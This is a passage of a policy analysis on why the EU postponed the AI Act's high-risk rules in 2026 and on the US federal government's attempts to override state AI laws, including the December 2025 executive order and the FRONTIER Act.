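On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, also called for a delay. In a public letter, they asked the Commission to "stop the clock" for two years on both the high-risk rules and the rules on general-purpose models. They argued that complicated regulation was making it harder for European industry to compete globally. A Commission spokesman replied the next day that there would be no pause.

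Many governments missed the 2 August deadline to tell the Commission which authorities would enforce the Act. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their 31 August deadline to deliver the standards for high-risk systems. In September Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules until the EU better understood their drawbacks. In October the heads of government asked the Commission for more "ambitious simplification packages", including one on digital rules.

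Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that the draft package still contained no shift in the AI rules on 10 November. The Commission proposed one nine days later. The draft may have been the companion bill on data law, which the Commission published separately, in which case the timing is not evidence of a sudden change of mind.

### How the Parliament and the Council reached a deal

The proposal met little resistance from legislators. The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026. Niestadt reports that the two parliamentary committees in charge adopted theirs on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The full Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March.

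Both institutions accepted the delay but rejected some of the other relief the Commission had offered companies. The Commission had wanted to replace firms' duty to train their staff in AI with a duty on governments and itself to encourage such training. Legislators kept the duty on firms but weakened it. The Commission had also wanted companies to stop having to register certain systems they had judged not to be high-risk, but legislators kept a shorter form of registration. They also restored a strict test for when companies may use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to look for bias in AI.

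The main dispute was about AI inside products. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that negotiators had expected a deal in late April but could not agree on Annex I, the list of product laws. They settled in May. The European Parliament's resolution of 16 June, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), approved the agreed text and noted a Council letter of 13 May promising to accept it. The Council approved the text on 29 June. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules it postponed would have started to apply.

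### What changed

| Subject | Old rule | New rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems, such as hiring and credit tools | Duties start on 2 August 2026 | Duties start on 2 December 2027 | 16 months' delay |
| Annex I systems, meaning AI in regulated products | Duties start on 2 August 2027 | Duties start on 2 August 2028 | 12 months' delay |
| AI literacy | Firms must ensure that staff have a sufficient level | Firms must take measures to support staff, without guaranteeing any level | A breach becomes harder to prove |
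| "Safety component" | The definition leaves convenience and performance features in doubt | Such features fall outside it unless their failure would endanger health and safety | Fewer products count as high-risk |
| Machinery | The AI Act's high-risk duties apply directly | The Commission must write matching duties into the EU's machinery law by August 2028 | Machine builders deal mainly with one law |
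| Systems that a provider judges not to be high-risk | Full entry in an EU database | Shorter entry | Less public information |
| Marking of AI-generated content | All generators comply from 2 August 2026 | Generators already on the market have until 2 December 2026 | Four months' delay for existing tools |
| "Small mid-caps", firms just too big to count as small or medium-sized | Largely the same duties as big companies | Simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines | Lower costs for growing firms |

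The Annex III delay is sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, though some commentators, including the law professor Raposo (2026) in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, count it as seventeen.

The new definition of a safety component is narrower, but it still covers any component whose failure would endanger people, whatever the provider intended it for. Otherwise, whether a component has a safety function depends on what the provider intends it to do, so software that only sends a lift to the busiest floor would not count. Companies and authorities will probably argue about cases in between, such as a performance feature that could cause an accident only in unusual conditions.

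Machinery also remains regulated, because the Commission must add requirements to the machinery law that protect people to a level consistent with the AI Act. For the other products under direct AI Act rules, such as toys and medical devices, legislators made a more limited change. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, and it may then lift the overlapping duties. How far these changes weaken the law depends on decisions the Commission has not yet made.

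### Why legislators chose fixed dates

The Commission had proposed that the duties start only after it decided that companies had enough support, in the form of standards, official specifications or guidance. The duties would have applied six months after that decision for Annex III systems and twelve months after it for Annex I systems. If the Commission never made the decision, they would have started on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The Commission presented this plan to national officials in its slides, *Digital Omnibus* (2025).

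The Council and the Parliament kept those final dates and dropped the rest. Their stated reasons, in recital 40 of the regulation, were legal certainty and avoiding further delays. Under the Commission's version, a company selling recruitment software would not have known in early 2026 whether it had one year to prepare or nearly two. It would also have had to wait for a decision that every affected industry had an interest in influencing.

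The fixed dates give certainty, but they can make the rules apply later than the Commission proposed, and never earlier. If the Commission had declared the tools ready on 1 January 2027, the Annex III duties would have applied from July 2027 under its proposal, five months earlier than they now will. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, the duties will start anyway, as they would have under the proposal.

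That is weak evidence against the official explanation, because a delay meant only to wait for standards should end when they arrive. It is weak because companies disagreed about which version they preferred and the Commission itself had suggested both dates.

### Which systems escape the rules

The exemption for systems already on the market lasts until their design changes significantly. Under recital 39, a provider that has lawfully sold a single unit before the deadline may keep selling identical units without certification or any other additional obligation. A company could sell the first copy of a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and still be selling the same system in 2031 without having to meet the high-risk duties.

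Software rarely stays the same for that long, so updates will probably bring many systems under the rules. How many depends largely on what authorities regard as a significant change. If they set a low threshold, few systems will still be exempt after a few years. A high threshold would let providers keep improving exempt products without having to comply, and might even lead some to put off redesigns that would make their systems safer.

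### What legislators added and kept

The same regulation adds two bans that apply from 2 December 2026, one on AI that produces sexual images of identifiable people without their consent and one on AI that produces child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks a ban by selling a system designed to produce such material, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards, such as filters or training to refuse these requests, when such material is a foreseeable and repeatable result. A user breaks a ban only by using AI for that purpose. The Commission had not proposed either ban. The Council and the Parliament's committees added them in March, so the legislators who delayed the hiring rules were also willing to impose new duties on AI companies.

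The Commission's AI Office also gained power. It will supervise AI systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying general-purpose model. One example is a chatbot run by the developer of its model. The Office will also supervise AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Its inspectors may enter business premises, copy records and question staff. To make a company cooperate, the Office can impose penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day it resists.

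Businesses had asked for more central oversight to avoid dealing with 27 sets of officials, and many governments supported it because they could not find enough experts. The Commission expected the office to need 53 more staff for the new work and estimated that it would oversee at least 230 AI systems, plus up to 100 built into platforms. The demand for simpler rules therefore led to a stronger regulator on paper, but its strength in practice will depend on whether the EU pays for those staff.

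The part of the AI Act closest to AI safety law in the narrow sense is its set of duties on general-purpose models, which legislators left almost unchanged. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In one small amendment, legislators removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through a binding legal act, but companies can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

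### How late the standards were, and why

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, while the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the AI Act, which they adopted in 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal, records that the Commission updated the request to fit the final Act only in June 2025. That was less than three months before the standards were due.

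The standards bodies therefore spent two years working from a request that did not match the law. They also write standards by consensus among experts from many countries, which is slow even for familiar subjects. The standards for the AI Act were meant to cover matters such as bias and human oversight, where engineers have much less established practice to draw on than with brakes or wiring.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC said they aimed to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026, sixteen months after the deadline of August 2025. The delay for Annex III systems is also sixteen months. If the new target holds, companies will have eleven months between receiving the standards and having to comply, the same as under the old timetable. This is what one would expect if legislators simply moved the law back by as much as the standards had slipped, though the match could be a coincidence.

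National governments were also late in setting up the authorities that enforce the Act. Laura Caroli's *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* argues that this mattered more than the late standards. A company can legally comply without following any standard, by showing in other ways that its system meets the requirements, so in her view the Act could have gone ahead without standards, though at a higher cost to companies. But without national authorities nobody can police most of the rules, so she thinks the Act could not have worked properly.

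Even with these explanations, the Commission bears some responsibility for the delay. Recital 40 of the regulation also attributes it to the late arrival of alternative guidance and "common specifications", which are official technical rules that can stand in for missing standards. The Commission writes both itself. Governments or the Commission could have found some way to keep the original date if they had wanted to badly enough.

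### What companies told the Commission

In the European Commission's public consultation, 62 companies developing AI, or 77.5% of those that answered, named the lack of standards, guidance and similar tools as their main obstacle. Uncertainty about the scope of the law came next, with 52. In a separate survey of companies that had promised to follow parts of the Act early, three-quarters of the 44 respondents complained of ambiguous requirements and too little guidance, and just over half mentioned late standards.

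Small companies gave different answers. On a panel of small and medium-sized firms, 30% said their greatest difficulty was knowing which rules applied to them, and only 18% named access to standards and guidance. According to Niestadt, small firms generally asked for help with compliance rather than changes to the law. A delay gives them more time without clarifying whether the law applies to them.

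The consultation supports the official explanation, but its respondents chose to take part, so it isn't a neutral sample of opinion. A company that dislikes a law for its cost also has good reason to complain about missing standards instead, because that sounds more reasonable. Consumer groups and some standards bodies warned that slowing down would discourage companies from investing in compliance.

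The Commission reports that respondents of all kinds asked for targeted changes rather than a major overhaul, which would create new uncertainty. That weakens the idea that legislators were responding to broad opposition from European business, although the July letter shows that some large companies wanted much more than they got.

### Who lobbied for what

Niestadt also summarises the positions that organisations took on the proposal. Setting them beside the final text shows who got what they wanted.

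| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties on fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028 | CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta | Yes |
| High-risk duties a year after the standards are ready | The telecoms groups Connect Europe and GSMA | No |
| A start tied to standards and official guidance | SMEunited, for small firms | No |
| AI rules for regulated products placed in each product's own law | Several business organisations, in a joint statement | Yes for machinery, partly for other products |
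| A year for existing generators to start marking their output | CCIA Europe | No, four months |
| Continued registration of systems judged not to be high-risk | Civil society groups and the EU's data protection authorities | Yes, in a shorter form |
| A firm duty on companies to ensure AI literacy | The consumer organisation BEUC, European doctors and the data protection authorities | Only a weaker duty |
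| No reopening of the AI Act at all | Civil society groups and trade unions | No |

The final law contains the dates CCIA Europe wanted, but the Commission had already proposed them, so this doesn't prove that the lobbying worked. CCIA Europe's American members would also gain from a delay regardless of how their European rivals fared.

The machinery change is better evidence of business influence. The Commission had not proposed it, and the Council had asked only for guidance. Business organisations sent their joint statement on 12 March 2026, and the committees' report of 18 March included lighter treatment for products that already had their own safety laws. After a dispute that held up the whole deal, machinery got this treatment, though the other products mostly did not. Six days is too short for one statement to have persuaded two committees, but the industries concerned had probably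 been making their case for months. Still, the change addresses a complaint about overlapping laws, and businesses would have had that complaint even if the standards had arrived early.

### Where competitiveness comes in

The official reasons in recitals 2 and 40 are late standards, missing authorities and higher compliance costs. The European Commission was more open about competitiveness in other documents. In its slides, it described simplification as a "support tool to EU competitiveness" and counted the digital package as the seventh of its kind. Its staff document begins with Draghi's report and von der Leyen's plans for European competitiveness, and mentions the missing standards only much later.

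The programme as a whole was meant to improve competitiveness, but this particular delay happened because the law was not ready. The two explanations are compatible, since an official told to find burdens to cut would notice an unready law sooner and would be more willing to postpone it than to spend money on getting it ready. A commentary published by Jean Monnet Saar, a European law project at Saarland University, describes a similar combination, in which a broad political narrative favoured less regulation and companies' specific complaints supplied the actual amendments.

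Bieker and Nolan (2026), in *European AI FOMO*, put more weight on fear. They argue that worries about competitiveness and security, together with a "fear of missing out" on AI, turned the Commission away from its ambition to set rules for the world. If they are right, economic rivalry changed the law much as the two-country game in the previous section suggests, because officials thought that others would take the business. This explains the Commission's general mood well, but not why it relaxed some duties and left others unchanged.

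Much of what the EU calls competitiveness also has little to do with foreign rivals. An Italian manufacturer who fills in two sets of forms for one machine is wasting money, and removing the duplication would be sensible even if there were no AI race. Supporters of deregulation can still describe the change as a response to the race.

### Would the delay have happened anyway?

Some delay seems likely even if Draghi had never written his report and no politician had talked about competitiveness. In August 2026 the high-risk rules would still have had no standards, and many countries would have had no working enforcement. In 2023, before the Draghi report, the EU gave makers of existing medical devices until 2027 or 2028 to comply with a 2017 law, largely because too few approved bodies were available to certify the devices. The AI rules could also have started on time with hardly anyone to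 enforce them, which for the public would have been much the same as a delay.

The competitiveness agenda probably affected the form of the delay. Without it, the Commission might have written common specifications itself, or asked for a six-month delay and then reassessed. But the agenda gave the Commission a ready-made simplification programme that could easily include a long delay, and the Commission could add other relief to the same bill.

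The general-purpose rules come close to showing what would have happened under the same politics if the standards had arrived on time and the authorities had been in place. The companies behind the July letter wanted those rules paused too, and the American government disliked the code of practice. But the Commission published the code, a usable guide to the rules, on 10 July 2025, a few weeks before they were due to apply, and they applied on time. The rules that were delayed, in the same year and under the same Commission, had no such guide.

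The comparison is imperfect. Relaxing the general-purpose rules would have done less for European industry, because they fall mostly on a few large American companies. They also took effect before the Commission had prepared its simplification package. Still, the fact that they went ahead suggests that the competitiveness argument alone was not strong enough in 2025 to stop an AI law that was ready to start.

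The wish to cut costs, rather than the lack of standards, directly explains the other changes. Companies disliked the AI literacy duty because nobody could tell them what level of literacy was sufficient, and better standards would not have removed their objections. Nor would better standards have created a reason to lower fines for small mid-caps, or moved machinery into a different law. These changes are modest, but together they suggest that legislators would have weakened parts of the Act in 2026 even if every standard had been ready.

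None of this required anyone to have an opinion about AGI, since the argument concerned paperwork, dates and costs.

### A dismantling of rights, or a cosmetic change?

*The AI Omnibus*, a joint analysis by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and other European organisations, argues that the Commission should have helped companies comply by providing guidance, resources and timely standards. It says the Commission instead reopened the law before its most important protections had begun to apply, and turned simplification into deregulation. Niestadt records that Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying, called the proposal "an unprecedented attack on digital rights".

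The critics have a good case on procedure. The European Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment, saying its amendments were technical. Niestadt points out that the EU's own guidelines require one when a proposal is likely to have a major impact or when the Commission can choose between policy options. A sixteen-month delay to rules on policing and hiring looks like such a choice. The Commission admitted in its staff document that the delay could postpone benefits for fundamental rights, but judged this proportionate because applying the rules without support might be unworkable or extremely expensive.

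They also have a case on substance, because protections that start later won't help people harmed in the meantime. Someone rejected by a faulty hiring system in early 2027 will not have the protections that the Act promised from August 2026, although general discrimination and data protection law will still apply. If the employer's system was on the market before December 2027, the high-risk rules may not apply to it even after that date.

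Raposo makes the opposite complaint. She thinks the AI Act regulates too much and requires too much of high-risk systems, and she calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her account, the EU borrowed Draghi's language and gave itself more time but did not solve the problem. Most of the final text supports her. When the high-risk rules begin, providers will still have to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep records and arrange human oversight. The Good Lobby (2026), which campaigns for fairer lobbying, goes further and suggests that the omnibus might have made a complicated law even more complicated.

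The two complaints are compatible because they mostly concern different periods. Raposo is mostly judging the rules as they will stand after 2028, which have changed little, while the rights groups are judging what happens before then and what the episode might encourage. "Dismantling" is too strong a word for a law that kept its main requirements, gained two bans and gave its regulator the power to search offices. But the delay is cosmetic only if no others follow. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat it as a broad pause. That is sound legal advice, but a company that had prepared for August 2026 might reasonably wonder whether to hurry for the new deadline.

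The next changes could follow the Commission's "Digital Fitness Check", a review of how the EU's digital laws together affect European competitiveness, which it plans to finish in the first quarter of 2027. The Commission has said it will use the results to decide where to propose further adjustments. The EU would then have months to postpone the rules again before December 2027. If it does so even though the standards are ready by then, unreadiness will be a weak explanation for the delay.

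## How has the US federal government tried to override state AI laws?

Congress rejected two proposals to override state AI laws in 2025 and had still not passed one by the start of December 2026. President Trump has instead used an executive order, agency statements and lawsuits, which have much less legal force than a statute. He and his allies argue that the United States must stay ahead of China and that companies can't cope with fifty different sets of rules. They often make both arguments in the same sentence, although the two would justify different laws.

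### The revoked Biden order

Before 2025, the closest thing to a federal AI safety rule was an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government what they were training and share the results of their safety tests. The requirement initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a measure of computing power. Trump revoked the order in his first week back in office. He called Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry" in his own order of December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

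The revocation removed the main federal duties on developers of frontier models, the most capable ones, but did not override any state law. People who wanted binding safety rules now had to seek them from the states, which gave companies that disliked such rules a stronger reason to want state laws blocked.

### Two defeats in Congress

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority, so the moratorium's supporters needed no Democratic votes. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The law firm Fisher Phillips says the ban had by then been shortened from ten years to five, while Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the removed text as a ten-year ban.

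The result exaggerates the opposition to the ban. Only one senator voted to keep it, so nearly all of its supporters must have voted to remove it, presumably because they knew they had lost. Ted Cruz of Texas, who had introduced the idea, voted to remove it but still favoured a moratorium in December, according to the news site StateScoop. Still, supporters apparently could not count on fifty votes, even though Republicans controlled the Senate.

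The moratorium's opponents had little else in common. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans. A news story reposted on the blog Spiegelstuff (2025) credits a backlash from progressive Democrats and hard-line conservatives. Many progressives wanted stricter rules for technology companies, while many conservatives objected to Washington telling states what to do. Both had a reason to vote against the moratorium because it would have blocked many kinds of state AI law at once.

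That breadth probably also explains why the competitiveness argument failed. A senator worried about China might still not see how blocking a state law on deepfakes or children's chatbots would help the US beat it. The moratorium also offered no federal rules to replace the state ones, so voting for it meant accepting years without new protections in return for an uncertain gain to American companies.

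Republican leaders tried again in November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). This time they considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass legislation. Trump supported them, writing that the country needed "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes". He added that otherwise "China will easily catch us", according to *Republicans Seek to Revive Federal AI Regulation Preemption in Defense Bill*, from the news aggregator FeedBagel.

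Congress left preemption of state AI laws out of the final defence bill, according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology. A defence bill should have suited the president's argument about China, but two prominent Republican governors, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, opposed the idea. The Washington Stand, a conservative outlet, reports that more than 200 state legislators also wrote to Congress against it, and quotes Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene as saying that "federalism must be preserved". On 2 December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, admitted that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for it. Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) describes this as the technology companies' second defeat of the year.

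### What the December order does

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, days after negotiators had published the defence bill without preemption. The order gives federal agencies several jobs:

- The attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The deadline was 11 March 2026.
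- States on that list lose access to part of the Broadband Equity Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which pays for internet connections. They lose only "non-deployment" money, the part not needed to build networks.
- Other agencies must consider adding similar conditions to grants they control. A state that already had an offending law could still receive a grant by promising not to enforce the law while the grant lasted.
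- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, must explain when its existing powers override state AI laws.
- Two White House advisers must write a proposal for Congress.

The Commerce Department has to look in particular for state laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs". The order names only one state law, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, and claims that it might force models to give false results. The department also has to look for laws that force companies to disclose information in a way that violates the Constitution, for instance its protection of free speech. State laws on frontier models could fall into this second group, because they rely heavily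 on companies publishing safety plans and reporting incidents.

The order's exemptions for child safety laws, data centres and state governments' own use of AI restrict only what the advisers may propose to Congress. The task force could still sue a state over a law in any of these areas, and the Commerce Department could still call such a law onerous.

### Why the order is weaker than a statute

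If Congress passed a preemption statute, a company could use it as a defence as soon as a state tried to enforce a conflicting law. Trump's order gives companies no such defence. According to Baker Botts, the task force will have no real effect until the Commerce Department refers a law to it, the Justice Department sues, and a court blocks the law, which the firm expects to be slow. The referral may be unnecessary, since the order lets the task force choose targets that are not on the Commerce Department's list.

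The Justice Department also needs a legal argument that does not depend on the order. The order suggests that existing federal regulations may already preempt some state laws, but few federal AI regulations exist for a state law to conflict with. It also suggests that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Courts do stop states from favouring their own businesses over those elsewhere, but in 2023 the Supreme Court refused to strike down a Californian pork law that mainly affected farmers in other states. A safety law that treats Californian and Texan developers alike would be hard to overturn on this ground.

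By the end of November 2026, no court had decided whether the federal government could override a state AI law on any of these grounds. The closest a court came was on 27 April, when a federal magistrate judge in Colorado temporarily protected companies from penalties under the state's anti-discrimination law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that both sides had asked the court to suspend its deadlines because the state might soon change the law. The state changed it before any court ruled on the merits. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the Justice Department had argued in the case that the law violated the constitutional right to equal protection. That argument would be of little use against a law on safety testing.

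The funding conditions could have an effect sooner, because a state legislature may drop a bill to avoid losing money. They also have legal limits, since Congress created the broadband programme and set its terms, and the order withholds money only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". California is an obvious target. It has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

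The White House has also put pressure on a state without using any legal power. In February 2026 it wrote to the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate about a bill that would require large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and called the bill "unfixable". A state House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the administration helped to stop it. Such a letter takes little effort and contains nothing a court could strike down. It would probably work less well in California, where Democratic legislators have no party loyalty to Trump.

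### The March framework and the FTC's statement

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework proposing that Congress set a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework has no legal force, and Congress has not enacted it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, welcomed its emphasis on American leadership. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns on privacy and civil liberties, called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems".

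The FTC was supposed to issue its statement by 11 March, but on 1 July it voted 2–0 to ask for public comments on a draft. Broadband Breakfast reports that the draft treats a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Colorado had already replaced that law when the FTC voted.

The order told the FTC to explain a theory that runs roughly as follows. Federal law forbids companies to deceive their customers. If a state makes a developer change an accurate AI system so that its results look fairer, the results become less truthful, and selling them as accurate deceives the customer. Because the developer cannot obey both laws, the federal one prevails.

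The weak point is the claim that the developer cannot obey both. Suppose a company adjusts hiring software so that it no longer marks down applicants from certain districts. If the company tells employers about the change, nobody is deceived. Changing a ranking also differs from stating a falsehood, since there may be no true answer to which applicant is best.

EPIC told the FTC that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the FTC adopts the statement, it will only be the agency's interpretation of an existing law, and judges are free to reject that interpretation. The theory also has little to do with AI safety law in the narrow sense, because a duty to report an accident or publish a safety plan does not change what a model tells its users. The FCC's proposed disclosure standard would come closer to such duties, but Congress created the FCC to regulate communications,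 and its power over AI developers is doubtful.

### A three-year ban in exchange for federal rules

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unusually strong hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the AI policy debate afterwards, most visibly among officials who had spent months dismissing the security risks. Trump then signed an order setting up voluntary government reviews of new frontier models. Days later, on 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would override state laws, and Trahan had already drawn considerable criticism for this, according to Roll Call (2026).

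Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft paired limits on state laws with federal rules. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire licensed outside bodies to check it. They would have to report a serious safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in immediate danger. States could not enforce laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. This ban would expire after three years and would not affect laws on the use of AI, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

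It can be hard to separate development from use. If a state forbids chatbots to encourage self-harm, a company may have to retrain its model to comply. The company could then argue that the state was regulating how the model is built, even though the state would say it was regulating how people use the chatbot. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". Trahan's office accepted that the draft would override a Californian law on disclosing training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The Republican congressman Chip Roy called federal preemption a "non-starter". Bullock considered the draft the best federal proposal yet on frontier safety, but thought its preemption so broad that it would do more harm than good as written.

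### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and the draft's four other sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order. Larger companies must meet all the duties of smaller ones, plus additional duties.

| Type of developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main duties |
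|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety plan, with an independent audit every year |
| Very large frontier | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Pay a licensed outside body to assess its safety measures, with a report at least every six months |

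The Commerce Secretary could also order a company to stop developing or using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. In the bill, a catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The first order could last up to 45 days. After a written finding, the Secretary could issue another for 90 days and renew it if the danger continued.

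Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: public disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws and their rules on the use of AI, the protection of children and their own purchases. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the section targets.

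Those are AI safety laws in the narrow sense, so the FRONTIER Act, unlike the EU's delay, would weaken state rules on the most capable models and leave rules on hiring software unchanged. Whether that would be a rollback depends on the federal duties, because a company that had to pay for outside assessments and could be ordered to stop using a model might face tougher rules than before.

The bill's text, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), also has gaps that could leave the public with less protection for a time or in some cases:

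- The ban on state rules has no starting date of its own, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law. Large developers would have a year to publish their safety plans, and the outside assessments could start later still.
- The duty to report incidents applies only to developers above the computing threshold. But the ban on state reporting rules covers safety incidents involving any "AI model". Read literally, it would stop a state from requiring a smaller developer to report an accident that the federal government doesn't require it to report either.
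- The government could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but the bill gives it no power to lower them. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models within the rules.
- The word "new" is unclear. It could refer to state laws passed after the bill or to any duty beyond the federal ones. The sponsors plainly mean to include existing laws, since they name three of them, but a judge might read the text differently.

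Nat Purser, a supporter quoted in Capitol Releases, nevertheless praised the "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions", having had concerns about the earlier draft.

### What happened to the bill

The House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. The Democrats won the midterm elections in November, and on the 19th Trahan published an outline of a new version with floor preemption, which would spare stricter state laws. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to help build more advanced ones. Trahan had not released its full text by the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. The current Congress ends in early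 January 2027, so she will have to reintroduce the bill if it does not pass before then.

Under a federal floor, somebody has to decide which law is more protective. Suppose the federal law requires companies to report every serious incident within 15 days, while a state law requires a report within three days, but only if somebody was hurt. The state law has a shorter deadline but covers fewer incidents. A court might reach different answers depending on whether it compared the laws as a whole or rule by rule. Companies won't know which rules to follow unless Trahan's final wording settles this.

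The defence bill is again the subject of a dispute over AI, this time about chip sales to China. Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties want to use the bill to restrict sales of advanced chips, and they mention no attempt to add preemption. Preemption could still be added until Congress passes the final text. The chip proposals show that concern about China can lead to more regulation of AI companies as well as less.

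### Which argument carried more weight?

The race with China and the cost of differing state rules are separate arguments. If all fifty states passed the same strict law, companies would no longer face differing rules, but the argument about the race would be as strong as before.

| Attempt | Race with rivals | Cost of differing state rules | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 order | The order's overall purpose | The first of its three complaints about state laws | Ideological bias in AI, and states regulating beyond their borders |
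| March 2026 framework | American leadership, which CCIA praised | The call for a national standard | |
| FTC's proposed statement | | | Preventing deception |
| FRONTIER Act | A lesser reason for some sponsors | The main reason for preemption | Preventing catastrophes |

Trump's order begins by saying that the United States is in a race with "adversaries for supremacy" in AI and that its companies must be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. It never names China or mentions AGI. The White House fact sheet instead begins with the problem of differing state laws, under the heading "Preventing a patchwork of AI regulations".

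The order's instructions fit the race argument better than the patchwork argument. Officials have to find laws that are "onerous", and a law can be onerous even if every state has the same one. They don't have to look for state laws that contradict each other, which would be the obvious place to start if the patchwork were the main problem. Trump also complains that some states use AI rules to promote left-wing ideas, an objection unrelated to China or compliance costs. That complaint gets a good deal of attention in the order and led to the only lawsuit the Justice Department is known to have joined.

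In public, Trump has treated the two arguments as one. StateScoop quotes a December 2025 post in which he claimed that the United States was ahead in the race but that this "won't last long" with fifty states involved in approving AI. His claim assumes that dealing with several regulators slows companies enough to affect the race with China. That may be true, but he gave no evidence of how much time or money they lose.

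The patchwork of state laws was a more prominent argument for the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the bill as a uniform standard that would "prevent a patchwork of state regulations". Another sponsor, the Republican Erin Houchin, said that safeguards were needed "to stay ahead of our adversaries", but she was arguing for the bill's safety duties. The bill would also give the government power to shut down American companies' models, so its sponsors probably wanted more than to reduce the burden on those companies.

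### The case for one national standard

The case for a national standard is strongest for frontier models. A company usually trains a model once and sells it throughout the country, so it can't easily make one version for Illinois and another for Texas. The strictest large state can therefore end up setting the rules for everyone, including people who can't vote there. The harm from an AI-assisted cyberattack or biological weapon would also cross state borders. The federal government has intelligence agencies and more technical experts than any state, and it can negotiate with foreign governments.

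*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on 1 December at which Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, gave examples of practical problems with state laws. States may define AI products differently, so a company could be unsure whether it is covered. Some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal information they can collect or keep to do so. Small companies have fewer lawyers to sort this out, and some services might withdraw from difficult states. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025 and claims that preemption would save the federal government a great deal of money.

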